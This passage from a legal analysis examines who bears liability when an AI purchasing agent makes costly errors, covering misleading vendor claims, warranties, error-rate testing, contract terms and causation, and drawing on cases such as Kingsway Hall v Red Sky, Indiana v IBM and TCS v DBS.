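Because an agent's behaviour varies, a vendor can also easily mislead people with a real recording. Suppose an agent completes a purchasing task correctly half the time. If the vendor records five attempts, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one good video. If a salesperson presents that video as typical without mentioning the failures, that could be a half-truth. A live demonstration that happens to go well is harder to challenge, because the salesperson may have shown the client everything that happened.

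A benchmark score is the easiest sales claim to check. "The agent scored 94% on this test" would be false if, for example, the vendor had tested a different model from the one it was selling, and misleading if the test answers had been in the model's training data. A true score is a harder case when it has little bearing on the client's own business. A score on a public set of purchasing tasks does not show how the agent will handle the distributor's duplicate stock records. IBM's 80% figure was a stronger basis for a legal claim than most benchmark scores would be, because it referred to Lufkin's own requirements.

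Vendors' claims about an agent's autonomy range from boasts to precise statements. A court would probably treat "the smartest buyer you'll ever hire" as puffery. "Our existing clients let it place 80% of their orders without review" is a factual claim about other companies that the vendor can check. "It will handle 80% of your orders within three months" is a forecast, and a forecast that turns out wrong does not by itself prove fraud.

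Ramsey's reasoning about time could still help a client with a forecast like that. If the vendor's words imply that it studied the client's orders and has good grounds for the 80%, the client can show that nobody did the study. The more precisely the vendor tailors the figure to the client, the easier it is to argue that the figure implied some analysis. A vendor is much safer if it says that it hasn't tested the agent on the client's records.

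### How a seller could know that a claim was false

Vendors of AI agents often have better evidence about their products than EDS had about its schedule. They can run the agent on hundreds of trial tasks and record how often it fails, and they may have logs of how often existing clients correct it. If an agent handles 40% of orders correctly in the vendor's own tests, and the sales director, who has read the results, tells clients it handles 80%, the fraud claim is fairly simple.

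More often, the engineers will know the failure rate, while the salesperson repeats a figure from a brochure and believes it. Ramsey found only Galloway dishonest and rejected Sky's allegations against three other people at EDS. In fraud cases, English courts generally look for one person who was dishonest, and do not combine an honest salesperson's statement with an engineer's knowledge. A vendor could therefore reduce its risk by keeping its sales staff ignorant, although anyone who deliberately arranges this may be dishonest too. Fraud is even harder to prove if the vendor uses an AI agent to write its sales messages, because the vendor's staff may not have known what the agent told the client.

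The vendor may also have taken its figures from the model developer. Repeating them in good faith is not fraud, even if they are wrong. But a salesperson who presents them as the vendor's own results, without caring whether they are true, may be committing fraud.

English law also offers an easier claim that does not require dishonesty. Under the Misrepresentation Act, once the client shows that a false statement led it to sign, the seller must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. SCL reports that EDS was liable on this basis for saying in 2001 that it had a properly analysed new plan. A vendor that had never tested its agent would struggle to prove reasonable grounds. But the contract's liability cap will often cover this kind of claim, as EDS's did, so the distributor may not recover much more than it would for breach of contract.

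The timing of a model change can also affect the claim. If the vendor demonstrates one model and replaces it with a worse one before the client signs the contract, English law may require the vendor to correct the impression it gave. If the vendor makes the change a month after signing, the demonstration was accurate when the client signed, and the client has to rely on any promise in the contract about later versions.

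### Which view the cases support

Both cases support letting the contract decide who pays, though English law makes an exception for lies. Without fraud, Sky would have recovered at most £30 million for a project that it said cost £265 million. Texas law goes further and lets a contract protect a supplier even after a jury has found that the supplier lied.

*BSkyB v EDS* gives some support to the view that makers and sellers should pay, but only where the seller was dishonest, not where it merely knew more than the client. In England, the distributor could seek the whole $6 million if it proved that its vendor had lied about the 80% figure and that it would not otherwise have bought the agent. In Texas, with a clause like IBM's, the $400,000 cap would probably still apply. If the vendor honestly believed the figure, the cap would apply in both places.

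The most useful ruling would be an appeal court's decision on a supplier that gave a client good figures for an agent, withheld its own worse test results, and had a clear non-reliance clause in the contract. If the court enforced the clause, clients would have to get every figure they cared about written into the contract. If the court refused to enforce it because the client had no way to discover the results, suppliers would have a strong reason to show clients their tests before the contract is signed. A decision for Zimmer Biomet might help with claims about a supplier's tools and experience, but it would not settle what a supplier implies when it quotes a benchmark score.

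## What counts as a breach when an agent is sometimes wrong

A client that can't prove a lie has to show that the vendor or the integrator broke the contract. The distributor therefore has to compare the bad weekend with what the two companies promised. If the vendor promised that no more than 1% of orders would be wrong, the distributor can count the wrong orders. If the vendor promised only to take reasonable care, the distributor has to investigate how the vendor built and tested the agent, and may find that the vendor did both quite well.

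### Promising a result and promising care

A roofer who promises that a roof won't leak breaks the contract if it leaks. A surgeon normally promises only to operate with proper skill, so the operation can fail without any breach. Software contracts contain both kinds of promise, and much of the litigation is about which kind the client got.

The most common promise of a result is a warranty that the software will do what its documentation describes. If the manual describes a program that reorders stock at a set level, and the program doesn't do this, the supplier has broken the warranty, however hard it tried. But the supplier also writes the manual, so it can describe its agent as a tool that "helps buyers place orders" and add that its outputs may be wrong. An agent that orders far too much stock still fits that description.

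The law adds further promises unless the contract excludes them. The Uniform Commercial Code, which supplies the sales law of nearly every American state, requires goods to be fit for ordinary purposes. They must also suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller had reason to know of it and knew that the buyer was relying on the seller's skill. A description, sample or model can also create an express warranty if it formed part of the basis of the bargain. In English law, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 similarly requires goods to be fit for any purpose the buyer made known and of satisfactory quality, meaning the standard a reasonable person would accept given the description and the price.

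For services, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires only reasonable care and skill. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* explains that this does not guarantee any level of accuracy in what an agent does. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to count as goods, so a company that subscribes to an agent may be entitled only to reasonable care and skill unless it negotiates a promise of specific results.

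Many contracts replace even that promise with a clause requiring "good industry practice", roughly the skill and diligence of a capable firm in the same business. The industry has few agreed norms for agents, but Bristows suggest the phrase might mean testing for invented facts before release, starting with tightly restricted agents on clearly defined tasks, logging incidents, and telling users about known limitations. These measures all concern the supplier's conduct, and an agent can still make an expensive mistake after the supplier has taken every one of them.

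### Kingsway Hall v Red Sky

The High Court's decision in *Kingsway Hall Hotel v Red Sky* (2010) shows how much the implied promises can help a client when they apply. Kingsway ran a busy four-star hotel in central London. Red Sky had said it would stop supporting the hotel's old software, and recommended its newer package, Entirety, to handle bookings, check-in and sales. The hotel paid £49,999 plus an annual licence fee of £7,528, according to Construction Management.

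Entirety went live in October 2006, and problems began two weeks after installation. According to The Caterer's *Hotel owner seeks £150,000 in damages over failed IT system*, the hotel complained that the system overcharged customers, showed free rooms as booked and often froze. Months of conference calls and promised fixes followed. The hotel rejected the software in April 2007 and later sued.

Red Sky's standard terms excluded every promise about quality or fitness except a warranty that the programs would provide the functions set out in the "Operating Documents". If the programs didn't, the client's only remedy was Red Sky's maintenance and support. The terms also excluded lost profits and capped direct losses at £70,463. The IT lawyer Dai Davis, quoted in The Register's *Software liability ruling* (2010), said support-only remedies were common in IT contracts.

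But Red Sky had not given the hotel, Kingsway, the Operating Documents before it signed. In the extract of the judgment that SCL published, Judge Toulmin read the standard terms as written for a customer who studies the documents and demonstrations and makes up its own mind. Kingsway had relied on Red Sky's advice instead, so the warranty and the exclusions that went with it did not apply. The judge also found the exclusions unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act. Red Sky had offered its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis without clearly drawing attention to the exclusions, and it knew from other hotels what was likely to go wrong.

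Only the implied promises remained, and Toulmin held that they required Entirety to increase revenue and occupancy, speed up check-in and check-out, and process group bookings accurately. According to The Caterer's *London hotel wins compensation after IT failure*, he found that Entirety could never cope with group bookings, which Red Sky's staff knew the hotel depended on, and that the cause was "fundamental problems" with the system, not a lack of staff training. Out-Law's *Software company's liability clause was not 'reasonable', says High Court* reports that the hotel received £110,997.54 for lost profits, lost goodwill, the software and extra staff. That was about £40,000 more than the cap would have allowed.

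A promise that software will raise a hotel's revenue is close to a guarantee of business success, so it is a little surprising that the judge implied one into a contract for a £50,000 package. The judge could do so because Red Sky had recommended Entirety for this hotel's needs. A vendor that studies a distributor's business and then recommends its own purchasing agent may be taking a similar risk.

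Clients can't count on the same result. In *Southwark v IBM* (2011), a London council had itself chosen another company's software and bought it through IBM. In the terms quoted by Pinsent Masons, IBM excluded any implied promise of fitness, and the council acknowledged that the software had not been prepared to meet its individual requirements. Mondaq reports that the judge found the software fit for purpose in any case. Kingsway was also a little lucky. Its contract referred to the Operating Documents, and the hotel does not seem to have asked for them before signing. In iTnews' *How to reject unfit software*, the lawyer Anne Petterd wishes the judge had said more about this. She credits the hotel with keeping careful records and repeatedly telling Red Sky that it had not yet accepted the system, which helped it reject software it had been using for six months.

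### When some errors are normal

Hotels like Kingsway take group bookings, so software that can't process them is unfit for such a hotel. Toulmin therefore did not need to work out how often Entirety failed.

The distributor's agent is harder to judge. Suppose it places 5,000 orders a month and gets 50 of them wrong. Human buyers make mistakes too, so one wrong order does not prove that the agent is of unsatisfactory quality, and 50 may not either. A court would probably want to know what the mistakes cost, how many a competent buyer would make, and what the vendor told the client to expect. Fifty orders for slightly too much canned soup would be tolerable, but a single order for enough to fill a warehouse might not be.

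A breach is even harder for the client to prove if the supplier promised only to take care. Bristows think it is "very difficult" to show one if the supplier followed defensible processes. The contract will typically include the usual disclaimers and make the client responsible for accurate data and for having a person review what the agent does. An agent could therefore lose its client a great deal of money without anyone breaching the contract.

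Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) criticises the terms that produce this result, because an agent's output is a completed process, such as a paid invoice, and a vendor that disclaims the output is disclaiming what it sells. Bristows partly agree. They doubt that the standard terms still work once nobody is checking the agent, because English courts are reluctant to read a contract so that a party's main obligation becomes a "mere declaration of intent".

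The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers suggests a compromise in *Agentic AI contracts*. Vendors will rarely accept blanket liability for how an agent behaves, just as they won't guarantee that a system is secure. But they may accept liability for failing to monitor the agent, retest it or keep recent backups, because they control those things.

Bristows may also be too pessimistic about the duty of care. Its list of good practice is specific enough for a client to check. The distributor's vendor changed the model behind the agent, and if it didn't rerun its purchasing tests, a judge could understand that failure without knowing how language models work. But if the vendor ran sensible tests, the new model passed, and the agent still bought $9 million of stock, a promise of care would not help the distributor. It would need a promise about results.

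### The arithmetic of an error rate

A contract that promises "98% accuracy" has to specify whether that figure applies to steps or whole tasks. If an agent gets 98% of its steps right, a purchase takes 20 steps, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of completing the purchase without any error is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. To complete 99% of purchases without error, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

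In practice the steps affect each other. If the agent confuses cases with pallets when it reads the stock record, it will probably also get the quantity, the freight and the payment wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, they spoil fewer purchases. With an average error rate of 2% at each step, the share of error-free purchases could range from 60%, if no purchase contains more than one mistake, to 98%, if all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of purchases. An agent may also correct its own mistakes. The parties will therefore learn more by testing complete purchases than by multiplying the success rates of the steps.

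They also need a lot of tests. Suppose the vendor promises that fewer than 1% of purchases will go wrong. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through *n* trials without an error, and this falls below 5% at 299 trials. So it takes about 300 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the agent makes a single mistake, it takes 473 trials in total. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

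Such a test will fail many good agents. An agent whose true error rate is 0.5%, half the promised maximum, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. The vendor would reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few mistakes, or for a lower level of confidence. Either way, the parties have to decide who bears the risk that the test result is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the client's real work. Testing the agent on the same easy order three hundred times shows only that it can place that order. If some of the distributor's products have duplicate stock records and the trials include none of those products, the agent may pass and then fail every time it encounters a duplicate.

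Even with an accurate error rate, a client still needs to know whether the agent fails at the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures covering an agent's consistency, its robustness to small changes, how well its confidence predicts its success, and the harm it does when it breaks rules. To measure how consistent the outcomes are, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all the tasks. The score is 1 if every run of a given task has the same result, and 0 if the agent succeeds in exactly half the runs of every task.

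Two agents could each complete 90% of purchases but fail in different ways. One might always fail on the same tenth of tasks, such as orders in foreign currencies, and score 1 for consistency. The other might fail a tenth of the time on every task and score 0.64. The distributor could use the first agent safely by giving the foreign orders to a person. With the second, it would have to check every order or accept the mistakes.

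Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking and the harm it causes out of their overall score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also keeps its measures separate and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins. If the parties to a contract do that, neither can choose the pass mark after seeing the scores.

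### What the contract can promise

Mayer Brown separate the performance commitments in these contracts into four categories. The examples in this table are invented for the distributor.

| Commitment | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Deliverables, milestones, acceptance criteria, training | The integrator connects the agent to the stock and ordering systems by 1 March |
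| Operational | Monitoring, support, uptime, incident response | Support staff can suspend the agent within 15 minutes, including at weekends |
| Agent performance | Completed tasks, rework, handovers to people | At least 99% of orders match the approved purchasing plan |
| Business outcome | Cost, speed, errors, productivity | Surplus stock falls by 10% within a year |

The client cares most about the business outcome. An integrator could deliver an agent that works well but saves the distributor nothing, so Mayer Brown advises against defining success only by the agent's performance. The firm would also test business outcomes in the company's ongoing operations, not just in a development environment. But surplus stock also depends on customers, prices and the distributor's own managers, so the integrator will want a list of things the client must do, such as correcting its stock records,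 and relief if the client doesn't do them.

Mayer Brown would give the integrator that relief only if it warns the client promptly, carries on with the work that the problem doesn't affect, and completes an analysis showing that the client's failure caused the missed target. Under such a clause, an integrator that noticed the duplicate records during installation and said nothing would find it hard to use them as an excuse after the bad weekend.

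A percentage target can also give the client no protection against a few very large errors. If the agent places 5,000 orders a month, a 99% promise allows 50 wrong ones. Suppose the $9 million of unwanted goods came from 40 very large orders, and every other order that month was correct. The agent would have met its target even though its errors lost the distributor $6 million.

For this reason the contract also needs rules that a single wrong act would breach. Lander & Rogers recommend a list of prohibited actions, such as deleting data or changing security settings, and "negative testing", in which the client tries to get the agent to do prohibited things before accepting it. The distributor could also prohibit spending more than $300,000 in a day without approval. If the agent did so even once, the distributor could show a breach without statistics. Vendors might accept this limit more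 readily than a very low error rate, because ordinary software can block an order that would exceed it, whatever the AI model outputs.

### Selling the agent as a service

Faegre Drinker also proposes that the vendor do the distributor's purchasing itself, using its own agent, as an outsourcing company would use its own staff. The vendor would then be responsible for the quality of the service, and the contract would include measures such as timeliness, quality and volume. If a vendor refuses, the firm suggests adding error rates and turnaround times to the ordinary subscription contract. Where those are hard to calculate, the parties could compare the client's spending with past years, as long as they count the hours its staff spend checking the agent.

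Pricing is moving in the same direction. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* describes vendors trying charges per transaction or per automated workflow, and suggests that companies may eventually pay for each refund resolved or invoice reconciled. Payment then depends on what counts as a properly reconciled invoice, so the parties have to agree on an acceptable error rate at the start. The client gives up some control over how the provider does the work in return for a promised outcome.

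*Clorox v. Cognizant* is a useful test of the comparison because it involves an outsourced service that, according to the client, people performed badly. Cognizant, which signed an IT services agreement with Clorox in 2013, ran a service desk that reset Clorox employees' passwords. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk several times, asked for credentials, and got them without anybody checking who was calling. Clorox had to shut down systems, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox sued in a California state court on 22 July 2025 and is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage.

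The procedure Clorox says it gave the desk was simple. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), staff had to send callers to a self-service tool to verify their identity. If the tool was unavailable, staff had to check the caller's username and the name of the caller's manager, then email both the employee and the manager after the reset. Clorox says it sent Cognizant updated procedures in February 2023 and that Cognizant confirmed it had put them into effect (SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025)). Clorox also says it has recordings of the calls.

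Cognizant blames Clorox's own security. It told CRN that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*).

In March 2026 the judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The agreement limited damages, with exceptions for gross negligence and some data obligations. According to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the judge declined to strike out the $380 million claim and treated the handling of credentials as a critical security function rather than low-level administration. The judge ruled on the case as Clorox alleges it and did not decide whether Cognizant broke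 the agreement.

If the allegations are true, the breach is clear, because even one reset without an identity check breaks the procedure, however many thousands of other calls the desk handled correctly. But Clorox's claim looks strong mainly because it has a written procedure and recordings, and a client can ask for the equivalent when it buys an ordinary subscription to an agent. Outsourcing also did not prevent a dispute over what the vendor had agreed to do. A vendor that took over the distributor's purchasing might argue, much as Cognizant does, that it was not hired to look after the stock records.

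The comparison is weakest on the standard of care. If an AI agent skips an identity check, a court might judge the provider by what a careful help-desk worker would have done, or only by how carefully it chose and supervised the agent. A contract that promises only reasonable care doesn't settle which standard applies. A promise to check every caller's identity applies whether a person or an agent takes the call.

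### Reliability on paid work and the standard of care

Vendors will promise results more willingly if their agents can produce them, and the evidence on whether they can has changed quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them real jobs that professionals had already completed. The projects include product design, architecture and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and count the agent's work as a success only if it is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

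By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model's immediate predecessor scored 17.9%. AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, is probably closer to the distributor's needs. On that benchmark, the new model scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

These scores don't give the chance that a purchasing agent will get an order wrong. Companies usually give agents narrower and more repetitive tasks than designing a building, and expect far fewer failures. The Remote Labor Index also doesn't measure whether an agent that completed a project once would complete it again. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their results predate the newest models, so the gap may have narrowed.

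Even so, a jump in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes "good industry practice" hard to define. In October 2025 a supplier could hardly have defended letting an agent complete this kind of freelance project without human review. A rate of 41.3% is still too low to justify that, but for easier work, going without review may have become defensible between the signing of the contract and the failure. A contract lasting several years should therefore say whether the supplier must keep up with current practice or only match the practice at signing.

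A supplier's errors also become harder to excuse as models improve. If a newer model makes half as many mistakes at the same price, a supplier that still uses the old one may have to explain why. It would be in a stronger position if it had compared the two on the client's own task.

Following industry practice is not always a defence to a negligence claim. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, though carriers did not generally supply such radios. Like those radios, a daily spending limit is cheap and already available. A court applying the same reasoning could find the distributor's vendor negligent for leaving it out, even if every competitor did too. A contract that promises only "good industry practice" could give the vendor a better defence,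 because the vendor can point to those competitors.

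## Proving the cause and dividing the loss between vendor, integrator and client

Suppose the distributor proves that its vendor broke the contract by changing the model without rerunning its purchasing tests. The vendor will reply that the duplicate stock records would have led the old model to buy the same goods. If the court agrees, the distributor will recover little or nothing for the change, even if the vendor was careless.

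The vendor will also say that a buyer who looked at the orders on Saturday could have stopped them. Whether that argument reduces the distributor's damages depends on the kind of promise the vendor broke. Suppliers of failed software have made both arguments for decades, often with some justification, because their clients gave them vague instructions, bad data and late decisions.

### Indiana v. IBM

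In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system, so that people could apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker. The State cancelled it less than three years later. David (2016), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, describes long waits, misfiled documents and late decisions on benefits from the first twelve counties onwards.

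IBM had several facts in its favour. The State had designed the remote system, expanded IBM's work eleven times, and launched a health insurance plan that drew far more applications than the State had predicted. A recession more than doubled unemployment, and floods interrupted the rollout in 2008. That October, a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey.

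The trial judge, David Dreyer, wrote in his ruling that "neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). He decided that IBM's breach was not material, meaning it was not serious enough to justify cancelling the contract, and that the State owed IBM a total of $52 million.

The Supreme Court reversed the trial judge on the breach, mainly because the contract let the State cancel over a series of breaches that were material only when taken together. IBM had consistently missed targets for timeliness, and paying the agreed penalties did not excuse the delays. Its executives admitted that the State had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009.

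David dealt with IBM's excuses in the same way. IBM could request a change to the contract if the economy turned down, but it never did. It had to give notice if floods stopped it working, and it gave none. IBM asked for more money to handle the new health plan and got it, so it could not also use the extra work as an excuse. Nor could IBM blame the State's flawed plan, which it had agreed to carry out. The court looked at who carried each risk under the contract and whether IBM had used the procedure for passing that risk back. It never estimated what share of the delays came from the recession or from the State.

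According to David (2019), in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, a second trial judge then valued the State's losses at $128 million. She deducted $49.5 million that the State owed IBM for equipment and for taking over its subcontracts, which left IBM to pay $78.2 million. The State owed that money under the contract even though IBM was the party in material breach, so the deduction was not a division of blame.

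Justice Slaughter dissented on the damages. About $125 million of the award paid for a replacement system with more local staff and more face-to-face meetings, which IBM had never agreed to provide. He thought the State had caused that cost by choosing to buy something different. The majority upheld the award because it considered the two systems essentially the same. If the distributor replaces its agent with six human buyers and asks the vendor to pay for them, the two sides will have much the same argument.

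### The Queensland Health payroll

A new payroll system for Queensland's health department was supposed to cost A$6.2 million. Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* reports that the State paid IBM A$25.7 million for it, and that the accounting firm KPMG put the cost of operating it at A$416.6 million for the three years to June 2013. The system went live in March 2010 and began paying hospital staff wrongly. Some struggled to pay their mortgages or could not afford groceries.

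A commission of inquiry led by Richard Chesterman, a retired judge, heard 60 witnesses. Newman (2013), then the state's premier, told parliament that the commission had placed the project "in the front rank of failures in public administration". The commission blamed both sides. It found that IBM should never have been appointed (iTnews, *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*) and, according to a headline in The Register, that IBM had committed "ethical transgressions" to win the work (*IBM committed 'ethical transgressions' to win botched project*, 2013). But the State had not adequately told IBM what the payroll needed to do, and only one person responsible for overseeing the project had objected to its odd way of choosing a supplier. IBM accepted some responsibility but rejected many of the findings (Technology Decisions, *Queensland Government bans IBM from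 future contracts*).

No court divided this blame, because the State had already given up its claims in a settlement. In mid-2010 the State had good grounds to cancel the contract, since IBM had missed a delivery date of 30 April and had not fixed serious defects within the two days allowed. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (Chesterman, 2013) describes how ministers feared that IBM would walk out and the payroll would collapse. In September they signed the settlement, which required IBM to fix 35 defects by the end of October, including one that prevented staff from saving a payslip as a PDF. In early August the State had wanted IBM to fix 96.

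Chesterman found no evidence that the payroll would have collapsed. KPMG had advised the State to keep or replace 22 of IBM's 30 people before cancelling, and the contract barred IBM from threatening to withdraw staff as a bargaining tactic. But the ministers believed they could either sue IBM or get the payroll fixed, but not both.

The State sued anyway in 2013, over what IBM had said to win the contract. In December 2015 Justice Glenn Martin of the Supreme Court of Queensland held that the settlement had released IBM from the claim. A company that depends on an AI agent could make the same mistake by releasing the vendor in return for an urgent repair before anyone has worked out what the agent did.

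The State argued that it could not have got a senior barrister's opinion in time, because the barrister would have had to investigate every change request. Chesterman rejected this excuse too. The State had accepted those changes as variations to the contract, and IBM had missed a date in the contract as varied. The muddle over requirements, though very important to the inquiry, would therefore have mattered much less to a claim for breach.

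### Tata Consultancy Services v Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) checks the criminal records of job applicants in England and Wales. In 2012 it hired Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) to run its paper-based process and build a digital replacement. It hired Hewlett Packard Enterprise to host the new system. When the project ran late, TCS blamed the hosting and DBS blamed TCS's software. In *Tata Consultancy Services Ltd v Disclosure and Barring Service*, Constable (2024) records that TCS claimed almost £125 million, including about £14 million in service charges, and DBS claimed almost £109 million.

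Neither side recovered much of what it claimed. TCS argued that it could recover for any delay for which DBS was "responsible", which would have included the host's failures. The judge held that TCS had to show that DBS had breached the contract. According to *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v Disclosure and Barring Service*, a summary by Quadrant Chambers, which represented DBS, TCS also had to prove when it would have finished if DBS had caused no delay. TCS's expert analysis was too unreliable to prove this for the first part of the system, so that claim failed completely. TCS recovered £2.4 million for a delay of about three months on the second part and for DBS's decision to remove that part from the contract.

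DBS lost most of its own claim for delay because it never issued the report that the contract required "promptly" when TCS missed a milestone. Gowling WLG's *Exploring The Legal Ramifications Of Delays In IT Projects* (2024) explains that this failure barred any damages for the first six months of delay. For the later months, DBS could not prove that the delay had caused the losses it claimed.

TCS had also failed to send a required report within five working days of giving notice of a delay. But both sides had behaved as though that requirement no longer applied, so the judge did not let DBS rely on it. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against DBS in 2025, which cost DBS £1.592 million in delay payments. Mondaq's *DBS delay and decoding conditions precedent* notes that the judges saw no rational basis for enforcing one side's notice clause and not the other's, even though the clauses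 were worded differently.

After the judge offset the awards, including those over service charges, DBS owed TCS just under £5 million, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Ltd*. That was about 4% of what TCS had claimed in a trial that lasted a full court term.

Notice clauses may be harder on clients of AI agents than on DBS, which knew that its project was late. A client whose staff have stopped reading the agent's orders may not learn of an error until after the deadline for reporting it.

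### All or nothing in contract, percentages in negligence

An English court hearing a contract claim asks whether the breach was an effective cause of the loss, even if there were other causes. If it was, the supplier normally pays for the whole loss; otherwise the supplier pays nothing substantial. Once the client knows about the breach, it must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss.

The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 lets courts reduce damages for the claimant's own fault, but it applies to only some contract claims. In *Vesta v Butcher* (1988), the Court of Appeal allowed a reduction where the defendant had broken a contractual duty of care that matched a duty it owed in tort. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995), the court refused a reduction where a builder had broken strict promises about how it would do the work, even though the bank had not supervised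 the work properly. A client suing on a strict promise therefore doesn't have to prove that the other side was careless, and its own carelessness doesn't reduce the award.

Overlapping delays follow a different rule. In *De Beers v Atos Origin* (2010), a dispute over software for sorting and selling diamonds, the judge said that when faults by the supplier and the client delay the work at the same time, the supplier gets more time but no money. This at least stops either side from making the other pay for a delay that would have happened anyway.

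American courts also generally divide fault between the parties only in tort claims. In a contract claim, the client must prove that the breach caused its loss and prove the amount with reasonable certainty, which Lufkin failed to do. A client that prevents the supplier from doing its work can't sue over the failure. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer also can't recover consequential losses that it could reasonably have prevented.

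In a negligence claim, how much a claimant partly at fault can recover depends on the state. In California or New York, a claimant that is 60% at fault still recovers 40% of its loss. In most other states, it recovers nothing once its share of the fault reaches or exceeds 50%, depending on the state. In a few, including Maryland and Virginia, a claimant that was at all at fault generally recovers nothing. These rules seldom help to divide the cost of failed software, because the economic loss rule usually limits the client to contract claims.

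### What the Legal Statement adds

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to start by asking, as usual, whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. It accepts that an opaque system can make this hard to answer, but thinks the difficulty is no worse than in other fields. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce suggests that experts could examine the prompts and run different scenarios to see how the AI reached its output.

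For the distributor, an expert could recreate the state of its records on Friday evening and run each model on them 1,000 times. Suppose the new model buys far too much in 90 runs and the old one in 20. If the old model's failures would also have happened with the new one, about 70 of the 90 are due to the change. The chance that the change caused the bad weekend is then 70/90, or 78%. That is enough to win, because a civil claimant only has to show that its account is more likely than not. If the old model had failed in 60 runs, the chance would be 33% and the distributor would lose. By this method, the distributor wins only if the new model fails more than twice as often as the old one.

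English judges are wary of deciding a case on statistics alone and would want other evidence, such as a log showing that the new model misread the duplicates. The experiment also makes the all-or-nothing rule look rather arbitrary, because a vendor would pay nothing if its change made the agent 1.9 times as likely to fail but could pay for everything if the figure were 2.1.

Unlike the draft, the final Statement discusses cases in which several parties did wrong but no single party passes the but-for test. English law sometimes accepts that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage. *New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each carelessly discharges the same amount into a river, and the combined discharge pushes the pollution over a threshold.

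The principle matters most when there are more wrongdoers than it took to cause the harm. Suppose the distributor's warehouse can hold 10,000 pallets, and separate breaches by the vendor, the integrator and a data supplier each bring in 6,000. If any one of them had not committed its breach, 12,000 pallets would still have arrived. Each company could truthfully say that the warehouse would have overflowed anyway, so under the ordinary test the distributor might not recover the cost of emergency storage from any of them.

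So far, courts have used the principle mainly in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why it should not apply to AI, and points out that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. The Taskforce also mentions *Fairchild*, in which the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos-related cancer sue employers who had materially increased their risk, because scientists could not identify whose asbestos had caused the disease. Courts have kept that exception narrow and are unlikely to widen it to cover a company's loss on unwanted soup.

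Neither principle creates a claim for purely financial loss where none existed. Bristows say the draft analysed negligence in essentially the same way for physical and economic loss, but a claimant with a purely financial loss usually still has to show that the defendant had taken on responsibility towards it. The distributor may be able to show this for an integrator that advised it, but will find it much harder for a model developer it has never dealt with.

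Even if it was owed a duty, the distributor might not need to rely on material contribution for most of its loss, because a weekend's purchases can be divided order by order, unlike a cancer, which can't be divided between employers. If $2 million of the orders can be traced in the logs to duplicate records and the other $7 million to quantities the new model misread, a court can deal with each group separately.

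Contributory negligence applies more easily to financial loss. In *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways* (1999), the House of Lords accepted a 20% reduction in the damages a careless property valuer owed a lender, because the lender had lent imprudently. The Taskforce gives the example of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. It thinks the defence is particularly suited to commercial users. The defence can "reduce but not extinguish" liability, in the words quoted by Pinsent Masons, and the reduction depends on how blameworthy the claimant was and how much its fault contributed to the harm.

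APIL, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, doubts that the law is as ready as the Taskforce suggests. In its response to the draft, it asked for more work on errors that happen without obvious human fault, such as those caused by defective training data.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

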